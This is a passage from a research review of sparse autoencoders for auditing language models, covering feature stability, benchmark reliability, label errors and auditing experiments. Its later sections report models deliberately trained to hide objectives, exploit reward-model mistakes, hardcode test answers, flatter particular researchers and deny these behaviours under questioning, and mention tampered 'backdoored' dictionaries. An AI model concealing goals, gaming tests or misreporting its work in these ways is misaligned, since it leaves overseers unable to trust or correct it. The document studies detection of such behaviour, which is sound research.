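SAEs trained with different random seeds shared 42 percent of their features when they had about 32,000 features each and were trained on one MLP of Pythia 160M, a small research model. For SAEs with 131,000 features on an MLP of Llama 3 8B, the figure was only 30 percent. Comparing more seeds turned up more matches, but slowly. With nine SAEs for the Pythia model, about 35 percent of the features in any one of them still appeared in none of the other eight.

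Many of the features found in only one SAE were still interpretable. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87 out of 1. Its closest match in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and seemed to represent word fragments. An auditor using only the second SAE might never have learned that the model could represent these abbreviations.

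Longer training increased the overlap, and SAEs with the older ReLU activation and L1 penalty had more overlap than TopK ones. Wider dictionaries and those with more active features (a higher L0) had less. This is a problem for auditors, who would normally increase width and L0 to reduce omission.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more reassuring results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and found that a feature reappeared, on average, in about 75 percent of the other SAEs. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 30 and 42 percent, because Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions and used a different model and narrower dictionaries.

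Most features reappeared either nearly always or almost never. Those that almost never reappeared were active less often and tended to respond to word fragments, punctuation or capital letters. Removing them did little harm to the model's predictions, even when the team removed four times as many of them as it did stable features. Together, they covered much the same region of activation space from one SAE to the next, so the SAEs seem to have divided that region in different ways.

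This is only partly reassuring for an auditor. The team measured the effect on predictions across ordinary text, where a feature for a rare hidden behaviour would also have little effect. So an auditor shouldn't dismiss a feature just because another seed didn't produce it, though the feature's exact boundaries may then be due to chance in training.

Seeds also matter when comparing dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose learned from DeepMind's team that every SAE in the original Gemma Scope used the same seed. If the features of neighbouring layers line up neatly, that may be partly because their dictionaries started from the same random numbers.

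### How much do good benchmark scores mean?

Nobody has a list of the features a model uses, so developers test dictionaries indirectly. They measure how well a dictionary reconstructs the model's activations, ask a language model to check the labels, and see whether a few features can be used to classify text or edit the model's knowledge. Korznikov and colleagues tested these measures by applying them to dictionaries that were partly random.

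One version fixed the decoder directions at random values and trained the rest. Another fixed the encoder directions, so chance largely determined which text activated each feature. A third, "soft-frozen" version let the decoder directions move but kept their cosine similarity to their random starting points at 0.8 or higher. The main tests used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with about 74,000 features per dictionary and 500 million tokens of training text.

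| Measure | Fully trained SAE | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Label accuracy | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Classifying text with one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact and leaving others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These results are less damaging than they look, because the closest matches come mostly from the soft-frozen version, which is less random than it sounds. A feature that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction can still turn 37 degrees towards something in the data. That is a lot of room to learn in this model's 2,304-dimensional space, where two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. With the decoder directions completely fixed, explained variance fell to 0.58 and the editing score to about 0.6, so full training does achieve something. Even so, the completely fixed decoder did as well as a trained one at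 classifying text with one feature, at least at one sparsity level. Korznikov and colleagues think some features in such a large dictionary will match a concept by chance.

The paper presents its results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on SAEs, which seems right. A partly random dictionary can get a label accuracy of 0.87, so an auditor can't take a similar score as proof that the model itself uses a feature. The experiments didn't include transcoders, so they don't show whether transcoder benchmarks have the same problem.

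In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six tests from SAEBench, the standard collection. He first measured how much the scores vary by chance, running each test five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE and changing only the test's random seed. The label test was fairly steady, with an average score of 0.839, and a difference of more than 0.016 between two dictionaries would probably be real. Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP), which checks whether turning off the features for one class affects only that class, was much noisier. With 50 features turned off, its average score was 0.094, and two dictionaries would have to differ by 0.083 before the gap could be distinguished from chance.

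He then tested dictionaries at points during training, when scores on a good test should rise. With 500 features turned off, scores fell on both TPP and Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR), which measures how well turning off features removes a classifier's reliance on an irrelevant cue. On artificial data with known features, worse dictionaries got higher SCR scores when many features were turned off. Chanin concludes that nobody should use either test to judge an SAE.

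The other tests could usually distinguish very different dictionaries but were less reliable on similar ones. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each, and only seven of 34 measures reliably separated the variants. Four of those seven measured only reconstruction. The best of the other three was a classification test that uses 113 datasets, compared with five in the older version.

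Some published improvements may not be real. Narayanaswamy and colleagues reported that their training method raised the SCR score by 4.3 points for a dictionary with 160 active features. Chanin's results for a different dictionary on the same layer suggest that a difference is likely to be real only if it exceeds 3 to 9 points, depending on the settings. An auditor choosing between two dictionaries of similar design should probably ignore small score differences and test both on the kind of text the audit is about.

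### DeepMind's negative results, and the replies

Smith and colleagues tested whether SAEs helped with a task that mattered for its own sake, detecting harmful requests. They trained classifiers on about 4,000 prompts, some with jailbreaks, and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets with other jailbreaks. They expected classifiers built from a few SAE features to handle the new prompts better than a linear probe, because a classifier limited to a few clear concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

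Instead, the linear probe did better, scoring 0.999 on the new prompts. A classifier using only the best SAE feature couldn't even fit the training examples. One using about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the new prompts. Training the SAEs further on chats closed only about half the gap. The team said other groups' negative results had also influenced its decision to make SAE research a lower priority.

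*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods matched SAEs on a wide range of classification tasks. Simple methods even matched SAEs at finding accidental patterns in datasets, which had looked like a strength of SAEs. DeepMind's team had used SAEs to discover that its harmful examples were all instructions, while its harmless ones included questions. Kantamneni and colleagues could find such patterns by reading the texts that most strongly activated an ordinary linear probe.

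Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, replied that these experiments don't test whether SAEs break activations down correctly. Even a perfect SAE might not produce a better classifier, because a classifier that uses few concepts needn't generalise better than one that uses many. He also thinks SAEs could be useful when nobody can collect examples that isolate the unwanted behaviour. In earlier work, he and his colleagues had a classifier that guessed people's professions partly from their gender. They read the feature labels to identify the gender features and removed them, without any data that separated gender from profession. Deleting gendered words from the text later proved to work well too, and Marks said this made him less confident in the method on harder cases.

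Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, instead separate tasks by whether the researcher already knows which concept to look for. The researcher does know in the tasks where SAEs do worse than other methods, such as detecting a given concept or steering a model towards it. SAEs do better when the task is to find the concept, for example when someone asks which qualities of a headline predict clicks. A linear probe can't answer that question because it needs labelled examples of a concept somebody has already chosen. The paper includes auditing among the uses it considers suited to SAEs.

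The two sides agree more than they appear to. In the discussion with Marks, one of the DeepMind authors agreed that most of the good uses of SAEs were in discovery and generating hypotheses. They still disagree about how valuable this is, since methods that need fewer resources might generate equally good hypotheses.

This suggests using a dictionary early in an audit and other methods later. At the start, an auditor looking for hidden behaviour has no labelled examples, so the argument from Peng and colleagues applies. Once the dictionary has suggested a concept, the auditor can write examples of it and train a linear probe, which will probably detect the concept better than the dictionary feature that suggested it.

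### Labels that don't describe the feature

Most auditors first encounter a dictionary through its labels, and some of these are badly wrong. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that Neuronpedia labelled as web development instructions. Texts written to fit this label didn't activate the feature at all, because it responded to the programming language Dart. Another automatic label, "third-person singular verbs", belonged to a feature that responded to the word "Hates" in film titles.

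It's hard to say how common such errors are. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports a manual check of 100 machine-written descriptions that had scored zero against the existing labels. The existing label was at fault in 43.5 percent of cases, and the new description had clearly failed in only 27 percent. The overall share of bad labels should be lower, because the check covered only cases where the two disagreed. *DECODE* (2026) reports that different labelling models often give the same feature contradictory labels, and that there is no correct answer to check them against.

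A label can also pass one kind of test and fail another. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, ask four separate questions about each label:

- Do texts written from the label activate the feature?
- In ordinary text, is the feature more active where the concept appears?
- Do its strongest activations occur only with that concept?
- Does amplifying the feature make the model write about the concept?

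One feature activated on the expression "under someone's belt" but was labeled "belt". The label scored well on the second and third questions but poorly on the first, because most sentences about belts don't activate the feature. Puri and colleagues also examined the tenth of neuron labels for Llama 3.1 8B that scored highest on a common automatic test. Those labels scored below average on the third question, so choosing features by their label scores can make an auditor's list less trustworthy.

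A correct label for a feature may still fail to distinguish it from others. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, re-examined 722 features that experts had labelled by hand. The experts had used only 235 different labels, and 82 percent of the features shared a label with at least one other. They had labelled 101 features "plural nouns". Some of this overlap is harmless, because the features came from two models and many layers, and each layer may well need its own feature for plurals. But the experts' notes show that some of the "plural nouns" features were active mainly in algebra or scientific text. The usual label test can't detect this problem, because "plural nouns" correctly predicts when each of these features is active.

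Nearly all labels describe the text that activates a feature, which may not reveal what the feature does to the model's output. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) examined this effect by multiplying each feature's decoder direction by the matrix the model uses to choose its next token, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score without running any text. In Gemma 2, about a quarter of features pointed to a coherent group of tokens, such as "your" in several languages, although that share depends on the thresholds Liu and Deng chose. Many of the others may do something that no list of words would capture, such as directing the model's attention to an earlier token.

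Smith and colleagues also pointed out that a few unreadable features barely affect a dictionary's average label score, even if they are active on every token. Suppose that a dictionary of 16,000 features has 10 like this. They make up only 0.06 percent of the dictionary, but if 50 features are active per token, they make up a fifth of what the auditor sees. Smith and colleagues recommend also reporting an average that gives more weight to features that are active more often.

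### When the audited company made the dictionary

The largest suites come from the companies whose models an auditor would examine. Those companies choose the training text, the layers and which dictionaries to release, and even well-meant choices can limit what an auditor finds. There is no evidence that Google or Alibaba made these choices to hide anything.

DeepMind trained the original Gemma Scope SAEs for the instruct model on pretraining text formatted as user prompts, not on chats in which the model replied. Smith and colleagues later suspected that this had made the SAEs miss features specific to chat. Retraining on real replies made the SAEs better at detecting harmful requests, an important safety task. An outside user would have had trouble discovering this weakness from label scores or reconstruction on ordinary text.

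For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues used real replies, but the prompts came from public chat datasets. If a model misbehaves only when it works as an agent with access to a company's files, few of those prompts would trigger the behaviour, and the dictionary would be unlikely to learn a feature for it. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) warns more generally that a feature's meaning may not carry over to other text. In its example, an SAE is trained on data in which profession and gender are correlated, so a feature that seems to represent nursing might partly represent women.

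An auditor should be wary of a dictionary from the model's developer, just as a financial auditor wouldn't normally let a company choose which accounts to open. If the model's weights are open, the auditor can at least check the dictionary or train another one. The developer's choices are a bigger problem when outsiders can't do either.

Auditors also have to consider tampering. In *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) found that a tampered dictionary can change a model's behaviour when inserted into it. Auditors should therefore verify where a checkpoint came from and that nobody has altered it.

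### Checks an auditor can afford

An auditor of Gemma might find that a feature labeled "helping with crime" is active on an innocent-looking request. The easiest way to check the label is to write new examples without looking at the ones the label was based on. The auditor could write 50 requests for help with crimes and 50 similar but harmless ones, then count how many of each activate the feature. If it is active on 45 of the first 50, its true activation rate on such requests is probably between 79 and 96 percent.

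The auditor should choose the harmless examples as carefully as the harmful ones. McCann suggests taking them from texts that activate the most similar features in the dictionary, which tests whether the label fits only this feature or a whole family of similar ones. The auditor should also test the feature on a large sample of ordinary text, because an even split between harmful and harmless examples makes a feature look more precise than it is. Suppose a feature is active on 90 percent of criminal requests and 1 percent of other requests. In an evenly split test, about 99 percent of the requests that activate it would be criminal, but if only one request in 1,000 is criminal, that share falls to about 8 percent.

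Counterfactual prompts, which change one thing and keep the rest, can then show what the feature responds to. Smith and colleagues took a harmful request and asked the model to count the words in it, which keeps the alarming words but makes the task harmless. If the feature stays just as active, it probably represents the topic of crime and not an intention to help with it. The auditor can also reverse the test by describing a crime without any of the usual words. Each pair takes a few minutes to write, and a language model can produce hundreds.

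If the auditor wants to claim that the feature affects the model's behaviour, the next step is to remove it and see what changes. The result means little without a comparison, because removing any sizeable part of an activation can disturb the output. Liu and Deng paired each feature with a control feature from the same layer that was active on the same token, and matched the size of the two changes. Removing the tested feature had the larger effect on its predicted token in 88 to 100 percent of pairs, depending on the layer and model. An auditor can copy this design with a few dozen prompts. It's best to subtract only the feature's own contribution, because replacing the whole activation with the reconstruction would add the dictionary's errors to the result.

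An auditor can use a second dictionary for the same layer and site to check whether a finding depends on one training run. For Gemma 3, Gemma Scope 2 includes extra-seed SAEs that can be used for this. The auditor looks for a feature whose decoder similarity to the original is at least 0.7, then checks that it is active on the same new prompts. A dictionary from another group is a stronger test, because extra seeds from the same developer share its choice of training text. If no such dictionary exists, the auditor may be able to train one SAE for a few hundred dollars, based on the earlier estimate for a 70B model.

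If the second dictionary has no matching feature, the finding may still be real. Several features in the second dictionary may together cover what the first put into one, as the work by Gerasimov and colleagues would suggest. The auditor can test whether the finding is real by training a linear probe on the model's activations for the examples from the earlier checks. If the probe separates new criminal requests from harmless ones, and still does so on the counterfactual pairs, the model represents the difference whether or not either dictionary has a single feature for it.

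## Have public dictionaries helped auditors find hidden behaviour?

Public dictionaries have sometimes pointed auditors to something that researchers had hidden in a model. But in the experiments that also included simpler tools, prompting the model in unusual ways usually uncovered more. Most of these experiments use models in which someone planted the behaviour, because scoring an audit requires knowing the right answer.

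### A hidden objective and a private dictionary

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a secret aim and then asked other researchers to find it. The aim was to exploit systematic mistakes made by reward models, programs that score a chatbot's answers during training in place of human judges. Marks and colleagues taught their model about such mistakes and then trained it to exploit some of them. The model went on to exploit others that the training had never rewarded.

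Four teams investigated the model without knowing about its objective or training. Three found the objective with the help of SAEs, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data. Marks and colleagues then studied eight auditing techniques more closely, this time with the objective known.

The game is good evidence that an SAE can contribute to a successful audit, but much weaker evidence about public suites, because the SAE was private and outside auditors can rarely search a model's training data. The teams also had different levels of access and combined several methods, so the result doesn't show how many would have succeeded without an SAE.

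### Public dictionaries and three kinds of secret

Cywiński and colleagues ran a similar game with public dictionaries. Besides the Gemma 2 9B model that hides the user's gender, they trained a version of Gemma that gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it. They also trained Llama 3.3 70B to obey instructions written in Base64, a code that turns text into letters and digits, and to refuse to reveal those instructions.

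A smaller language model, acting as the auditor, received one exchange with the audited model plus the output of one tool, and guessed the secret. For the two Gemma models, the features came from Gemma Scope and the labels from Neuronpedia. For Llama, the features came from Goodfire's SAE at layer 50. The auditor received either the labels of the top features or, for each feature, the tokens most similar to its direction.

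Two other tools read the model's activations but need no dictionary. The logit lens takes an activation from the middle of the model and works out which token the model would predict if it stopped there. Token similarity compares the activation with the vector the model stores for each token.

The black-box tools need only text. With prefilling, the auditor writes the opening of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. With user persona sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own. This can reveal the secret because the model learned to keep it when speaking as the assistant.

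The table shows the auditor's results when the prompt asked directly for the secret. The figures are success rates in percent, except for the coded instruction, where they are similarity scores out of 100 for the best of five guesses.

| What the auditor saw | Secret word | Coded instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exchange alone | 1.1 | 13.4 | 50.5 |
| With logit lens | 4.1 | 21.4 | 66.2 |
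| With token similarity | 2.8 | 52.2 | 57.9 |
| With SAE labels | 1.4 | 26.3 | 87.0 |
| With SAE tokens | 2.9 | 42.5 | 60.7 |
| With prefilling | 4.3 | 95.9 | 95.5 |
| With user persona sampling | 7.2 | 96.8 | 97.7 |

A public suite succeeded in the test on the user's gender. Its SAE labels beat every other method that reads activations by at least 20 points, even though Google had trained the SAEs long before anyone planted the secret. When the team instead took labels from the original Gemma on ordinary prompts, the auditor was right 50 percent of the time, no better than chance. So the labels were picking up the planted knowledge and not something in the prompts.

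The task was also much easier than most audits. The auditor knew that the model had learned the user's gender and only had to choose between two answers. The researchers read the activations at words like "I" and "my", where they expected the model to represent the user. Someone who didn't know what the secret was about would have had to search every token for a feature of unknown meaning.

Asking directly for the secret word hardly worked with any tool. When the prompt asked for a hint, the model had to use the word internally, and the auditor did much better. It guessed correctly 42.1 percent of the time from the exchange alone, 62.4 percent with SAE labels and 84.7 percent with SAE tokens. But it reached 84.0 percent with the logit lens and 85.1 percent with token similarity, so on this task it did about as well without a dictionary.

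SAE features can be presented as labels or as lists of tokens, and the two suit different secrets. A list of tokens can contain a secret word itself, while a label such as "precious metals" is too broad to identify it. Labels did better for a trait like gender, which has no single token. On ordinary prompts, though, they lowered the score for the coded instruction from 23.7 to 19.9. An auditor won't know in advance which form suits the secret and should look at both.

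Prefilling and user persona sampling clearly worked best on two of the three secrets. They needed some tuning too, since prefilling's success rate on the gender model ranged from 45 to 88 percent across ten openings that the team tried beforehand. Both also require the auditor to write parts of the conversation that an ordinary chat interface doesn't give access to, which is always possible with an open-weight model.

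In an earlier draft, the tools that read activations had seemed much better at finding the secret word. Cywiński and colleagues traced this to the training data, which contained little except the guessing game, so the model's activations were always biased towards the secret. They added ten times as much unrelated chat and repeated the experiment. A tool's success at finding a planted secret may therefore depend on how researchers trained the secret into the model.

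### AuditBench's 56 models

AuditBench is a much larger test, and its auditor has to work out what kind of behaviour is hidden. Sheshadri and colleagues trained models based on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct to each have one of 14 behaviours. One is making up citations about AI safety, and another is giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers while treating everyone else normally. A third, "Hardcode Test Cases", is responding to impossible programming problems by writing in the answers the tests expect and presenting this as a solution.

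The team taught some models each behaviour from 6,000 chats, half of which showed the behaviour, and others from 40,000 invented documents about a model that behaves this way. They then trained every model not to confess, using one of two methods. One showed the model good denials, and the other, called KTO, also penalised confessions. Combining the 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of training against confession gives 56 models.

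The auditor was an agent, a program in which a language model decides what to do next. The model was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The agent could always chat with the target, and in most set-ups it also had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any guess matched the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits for each pairing of target model and tool, or 896 per tool.

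The agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of audits with chat alone. Text completion, in which the target continues raw text without any chat format, raised this to 58.0 percent. User persona sampling reached 53.2 percent and prefilling 51.6 percent. These gains depended on a helper model that wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time. When the agent had to write its own prompts for these tools, it did no better than with chat alone.

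Neither SAEs nor the logit lens gave the agent much benefit on any of the four kinds of target. Sheshadri and colleagues also tested two kinds of steering and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. On models that had learned from documents and seen only good denials, the agent's success rate averaged 46.9 percent across the five tools, compared with 40.2 percent with chat alone. On the KTO-trained models, the five tools lowered success by three to four points.

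These figures come from a corrected version of the experiments. An error in the KTO training data had made some target models write fake user messages, so the team fixed the error, retrained those models and repeated the experiments. The March 2026 summary by Sheshadri and colleagues gives slightly different numbers, such as about 37 percent for chat alone, but the same overall ranking.

If an auditor began with a 10 percent suspicion of hidden behaviour and found none, the earlier formula for findings of absence would lower that suspicion only to 6.7 percent at the rate for chat alone, and to 4.5 percent at the rate for text completion.

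Real audits might go worse. The agent knew that each model had a planted behaviour, and the benchmark includes no models without one, so it doesn't measure how often the agent would report a planted behaviour where there was none. A commenter on the forum post by Sheshadri and colleagues also pointed out that one correct guess in ten is a low standard. A regulator who received ten guesses, nine of them wrong, would still have most of the investigating to do.

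### One behaviour that the SAE helped to find

The SAE clearly helped on one target, a model that expresses scepticism when users bring up specific AI legislation. In audits of the version that had learned this behaviour from documents and seen only good denials, the agent identified it in one of 16 audits with chat alone and in eight with the SAE. The list of active features included some for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government. The agent then asked about AI policy until the model showed a bias against regulating AI but not other fields.

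If the SAE had made no difference, a gap this large in its favour would appear in fewer than one comparison in 100. The benchmark has 56 models, so one such gap isn't remarkable by itself. Chance is still an unlikely explanation, because the features were about the right subject and the agent acted on them.

A dictionary is best suited to suggesting topics that the auditor hadn't thought of, but the agent didn't need an SAE for this. It succeeded in 14 of 16 audits with an activation oracle, and in 15 with each of prefilling and text completion when the helper model wrote the prompts.

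### Why good evidence didn't lead to findings

Sheshadri and colleagues also checked whether each tool's output contained useful evidence. They gave the output to a language model that knew the planted behaviour and asked whether the output suggested that behaviour. Some tools did well on this check but didn't help the agent, a mismatch the team calls the tool-to-agent gap.

Part of the reason is that evidence is easier to recognise when you already know the answer. On one of the models that fake programming solutions, the SAE showed a feature labelled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". Anyone who knew about the behaviour would see the connection. The agent saw a feature about programming, asked some general questions about puzzles and code, and never tried the kind of problem that would have exposed the faking.

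This also happened with black-box evidence. One planted behaviour makes a model more and more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Summaries from Petri, an automated tool that tests models in many scenarios, described this behaviour directly, but the agent mistook it for flattery.

A tool can also distract the agent. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target only about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and many of their questions followed up suspicions from the summaries. They did worse overall, at 30.9 percent. Agents did worse still, at 22.3 percent, when the models were steered towards honesty, because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have and the agents pursued those.

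Agents also underused some of their tools. In two thirds of the audits where plain text completion was available, the agent never used it. The helper model fixed this by generating the prompts and running them all at once.

The SAE tool had no equivalent. It returned one fixed list of features from 50 generic prompts, and the agent couldn't run its own prompts through the dictionary, read the snippets behind a label, or suppress a feature to see what changed. AuditBench therefore tested whether a list of labels helps an auditor. This is useful to know because many people will start with one, but the test left out most of the steps that would turn a label into a finding.

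Another experiment suggests that coming up with the right idea isn't the only difficulty. Anthropic built a system called CHIVE that looks for prompt changes that alter a model's behaviour. Anthropic then gave other agents a transcript and a claim that a particular change had an effect, and asked them to judge whether the claim was true. Some agents also had an SAE or another tool for reading the model's activations, but none of these did better than an agent with only the transcript.

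### Why did the SAE help so little?

The SAE covered only layer 50 of Llama's 80 layers. The logit lens read the same layer and also did poorly, while the activation oracles read layer 40 and did better. Layer 50 may therefore have been a poor choice, but oracles differ from SAEs in many other ways, and the honesty steering that did so badly also used layer 40. Training an SAE at layer 40 and repeating the audits would test this. The SAE would cost about $245 by the earlier estimate, so most of the effort would go into the audits.

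Goodfire also trained its SAE on the original Llama, before Sheshadri and colleagues planted anything. If the new training gave a model a direction that the original didn't use, the SAE would have no feature for it. This probably isn't the main cause, because most of the planted behaviours involve ordinary subjects such as Russia, flattery or animal welfare, for which an older dictionary may well have features. Older dictionaries also revealed the user's gender and the hostility to regulation. Goodfire's removal of features it considered harmful might have hidden something too, but most of those features concerned violent content, which few of the 14 behaviours resemble.

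A more serious problem is that many of the behaviours appear only in certain situations. A model that favours Anthropic researchers need not represent Anthropic when a stranger asks about its goals. Even if the right features were active, "praise" and "Anthropic" are both ordinary things for a chatbot to represent, and only the combination is strange. None of the tools that read or change activations helped the agent find this behaviour. User persona sampling did, because the target generated messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then tried different employers and saw that the responses differed. An auditor could have run those messages through the SAE as well, but the fixed prompts didn't allow it.

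The feature lists were also noisy. The tool ranked features by strength alone, without the correction for common features that Cywiński and colleagues had used. A language model then discarded features about grammar and formatting, but the tool didn't remove features that were just as active in the original Llama on the same prompts. Removing them might have made the list much shorter. Auditors of a modified open model can often make this comparison because the original is public too.

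Newer tools avoid fixed labels. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. A description that leaves out something important makes the activation harder to rebuild, so the training rewards complete descriptions. They have released trained versions for open models. Auditors still have to choose what to read. *NLA Verbalizations on AuditBench Llama 70B*, which applies the method to AuditBench, selected tokens partly by how badly the second model rebuilt their activations, because passing on a full description of every token wasn't feasible.

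A more capable agent might have made better use of the SAE, and Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap between tools and agents may narrow as agents improve. But that wouldn't necessarily strengthen the case for dictionaries, since a better agent would also write better prompts and find more by chatting with the model.

Some of the target models may have favoured black-box tools. Models trained on documents tended to produce similar documents when asked to continue raw text, and text completion succeeded in more than 80 percent of audits of these models. This partly explains why SAEs did worse than text completion, but not why they added so little to chat. On the KTO-trained models that had learned from chats, where this advantage had mostly disappeared, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points.

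That surprised one commenter on the post by Sheshadri and colleagues. The team had trained the models to resist questioning but had done nothing to hide the behaviours from tools that read activations, so one might have expected those tools to do better than other tools on the models that were best at denial. The commenter took the result as evidence against this kind of interpretability for auditing. Another agreed, but thought it was mainly evidence against current methods, since researchers have explored only a small part of what is possible.

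The second view seems closer to what the experiment can support. The experiment is fairly strong evidence that giving an agent a list of SAE labels adds little to ordinary questioning, but weak evidence about an auditor who chooses the layer and the prompts and tests each suspicion on the model. Still, supporters of dictionaries can't assume that such an auditor would do much better, and so far they have no comparable experiment showing it.

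Real audits may also be harder for every tool. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small, readable part of its internal state. A behaviour that develops gradually during ordinary training may leave less obvious traces.

### The open copy of the hidden-objective model

In late 2025, Anthropic researchers made a public copy of the model that Marks and colleagues had used in their game. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on invented documents about 52 biases of reward models, following the original training stages. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* announced the release of the model and its training data, and reported that the model hid its objective from automated questioning. Outsiders could now study this kind of model without Anthropic's permission or its private SAE.

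One of the first results came from *43 SAE Features Differentiate Concealment from Confession*, which compares SAE features across 3,573 pairs of replies. In each pair, the model conceals its objective in one reply and confesses it in the other. When every feature in a dictionary is tested, many will seem to differ by chance, so the analysis used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual significance threshold by the number of tests. For a dictionary of 65,536 features, the p-value would need to be below about 0.0000008. After this correction, 43 features were still consistently more active when the model was concealing its objective.

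The difference appeared again in another release of the data, but only when the analysis covered just the model's replies. Averaging over the whole conversation made it disappear. This matters for auditors because many activation summaries average over everything, including the user's text.

It is less clear what the 43 features represent. One activates on appreciative replies that avoid the question, and another on standard phrases in which a chatbot describes itself. A model can produce either kind of text without hiding anything. A comparison with the original Llama showed that some of the features reflected existing habits of speech, which training had amplified. Feature 33404 is more likely to be new, because it was absent from the original model. A follow-up, *When Are Concealment Features Learned*, tracks this feature and three others across the three stages of training.

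These features could help an auditor notice when this model is being evasive. They didn't reveal what it was hiding, and the analysis depended on pairs of concealing and confessing replies that an auditor wouldn't have at the start of an audit. With that many labelled examples, a linear probe would probably work just as well. The analysis is more useful for showing how a public model, public data and a dictionary let one person continue work that began inside a company.

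A different method has revealed more of the copy's hidden behaviour. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) made about 600 versions of Llama 3.3 70B with known behaviours. They trained a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, that makes each version describe its own behaviour when asked. An auditor can add the adapter to a new version of the same model and ask that version what is unusual about it.

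With the adapter, the public copy's answers disclosed 16 of its 52 biases, compared with 2 without the adapter. The answers never mentioned the objective behind all the biases, which was to please reward models. Giving the adapter to the AuditBench agent raised its success rate to 59 percent, compared with 53 percent for the next-best tool and 44 percent for the best existing tool for reading or changing activations.

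The adapter's reports also need checking. It described a tendency to underperform on purpose in 15.8 percent of answers from AuditBench models that have no such tendency, and in 33 percent of answers from two models that do. This is still an improvement, because ten earlier detection methods had failed to identify those two models reliably.

An adapter, like a dictionary, is a downloadable file that can only be used with the model's weights. Its success suggests that having the weights helps outside auditors a lot, even when SAEs don't. But its answers mostly describe behaviours that training added after the adapter's starting point. When Shenoy and colleagues planted two behaviours before making the adapter, only 8 and 10 percent of its answers mentioned them, compared with 22 and 26 percent when they planted them afterwards.

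Auditors can use a dictionary without having a starting model that is free of hidden behaviour. The earlier study of censored Chinese models is closer to a real audit than any of the studies with planted secrets, because nobody had planted the behaviour it examined. However, the researchers already knew which subject to ask about.

Neither Cywiński and colleagues nor Sheshadri and colleagues tested Gemma Scope 2. Gemma Scope 2 would allow a fairer test of public dictionaries than a single SAE for Llama did, because it covers every layer and includes dictionaries trained on chats. An experimenter could plant the AuditBench behaviours in Gemma 3 27B, then have one group of agents run their own prompts through the suite and another use the same amount of computing on more conversations.

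## Can a dictionary made for one model be reused on the next?

An auditor can usually reuse a dictionary on a fine-tuned version of the same model, with a small loss of accuracy. Reusing it on a new generation of the model is harder, because the new model's activations have a different layout and the old dictionary doesn't work on them without some kind of translation. Translation methods published since 2025 carry over many concepts that the old and new models share. There is much less evidence that they help with behaviour that only the new model has, which is often what auditors are looking for.

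### From a base model to its chat version

A chat model has the same layers and activation length as the base model it came from, so a dictionary trained on the base model runs on it without changes. This is useful because most public SAEs for Gemma 2, Llama and Qwen were trained on base models.

Mistral 7B is an example of how much accuracy an auditor might lose by reusing a base model's SAE on the chat model. An SAE trained on the middle of the base model explains 68.1 percent of the variance in the base model's activations on web text, and 60.9 percent of the variance in the chat model's activations. An SAE trained on the chat model explains 69.2 percent. The base SAE also uses more features on the chat model, 126 per token instead of 101. The effect on predictions is smaller. Replacing the chat model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction raises the prediction loss by 0.10 with the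 base SAE and 0.08 with the chat SAE.

Those figures leave out a few extremely large activations, mostly at the first token of a text or at line breaks. These make up less than 1 percent of all activations, but including them cuts the variance that the base SAE explains in the chat model to 32.2 percent. Further training on 5 million tokens of chat-model activations raises this to 65.4 percent, with the large activations still included. A chat SAE trained from scratch on 800 million tokens explains 69.4 percent.

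Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *Feature Drift*, using six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. They trained base SAEs with 65,536 features at three depths and changed the text and the model separately. Giving the base model chats instead of web text raised the fraction of variance unexplained by about 5 percent. Switching to the chat model on the same chats added only 2 to 3 percent. Most of the added error therefore came from unfamiliar text, and a developer could probably avoid much of it by including chats when training a base dictionary.

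The Qwen2.5 models lost hardly anything, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the many conversations in Qwen's pretraining data. This is mildly reassuring for users of Qwen-Scope, who mostly have to apply base SAEs to chat models, but the test didn't include the newer models that Qwen-Scope covers.

Reuse may work less well in the last layers. *DLM-Scope* (2026) studies Dream 7B, a model that writes by filling in masked tokens instead of going from left to right. On the instruct version, SAEs trained on the base model worked about as well as SAEs trained on the instruct version at five of the six layers tested, but worse at the deepest. Similarly, in Llama Scope's test on chats, only the last layer's dictionaries did noticeably worse.

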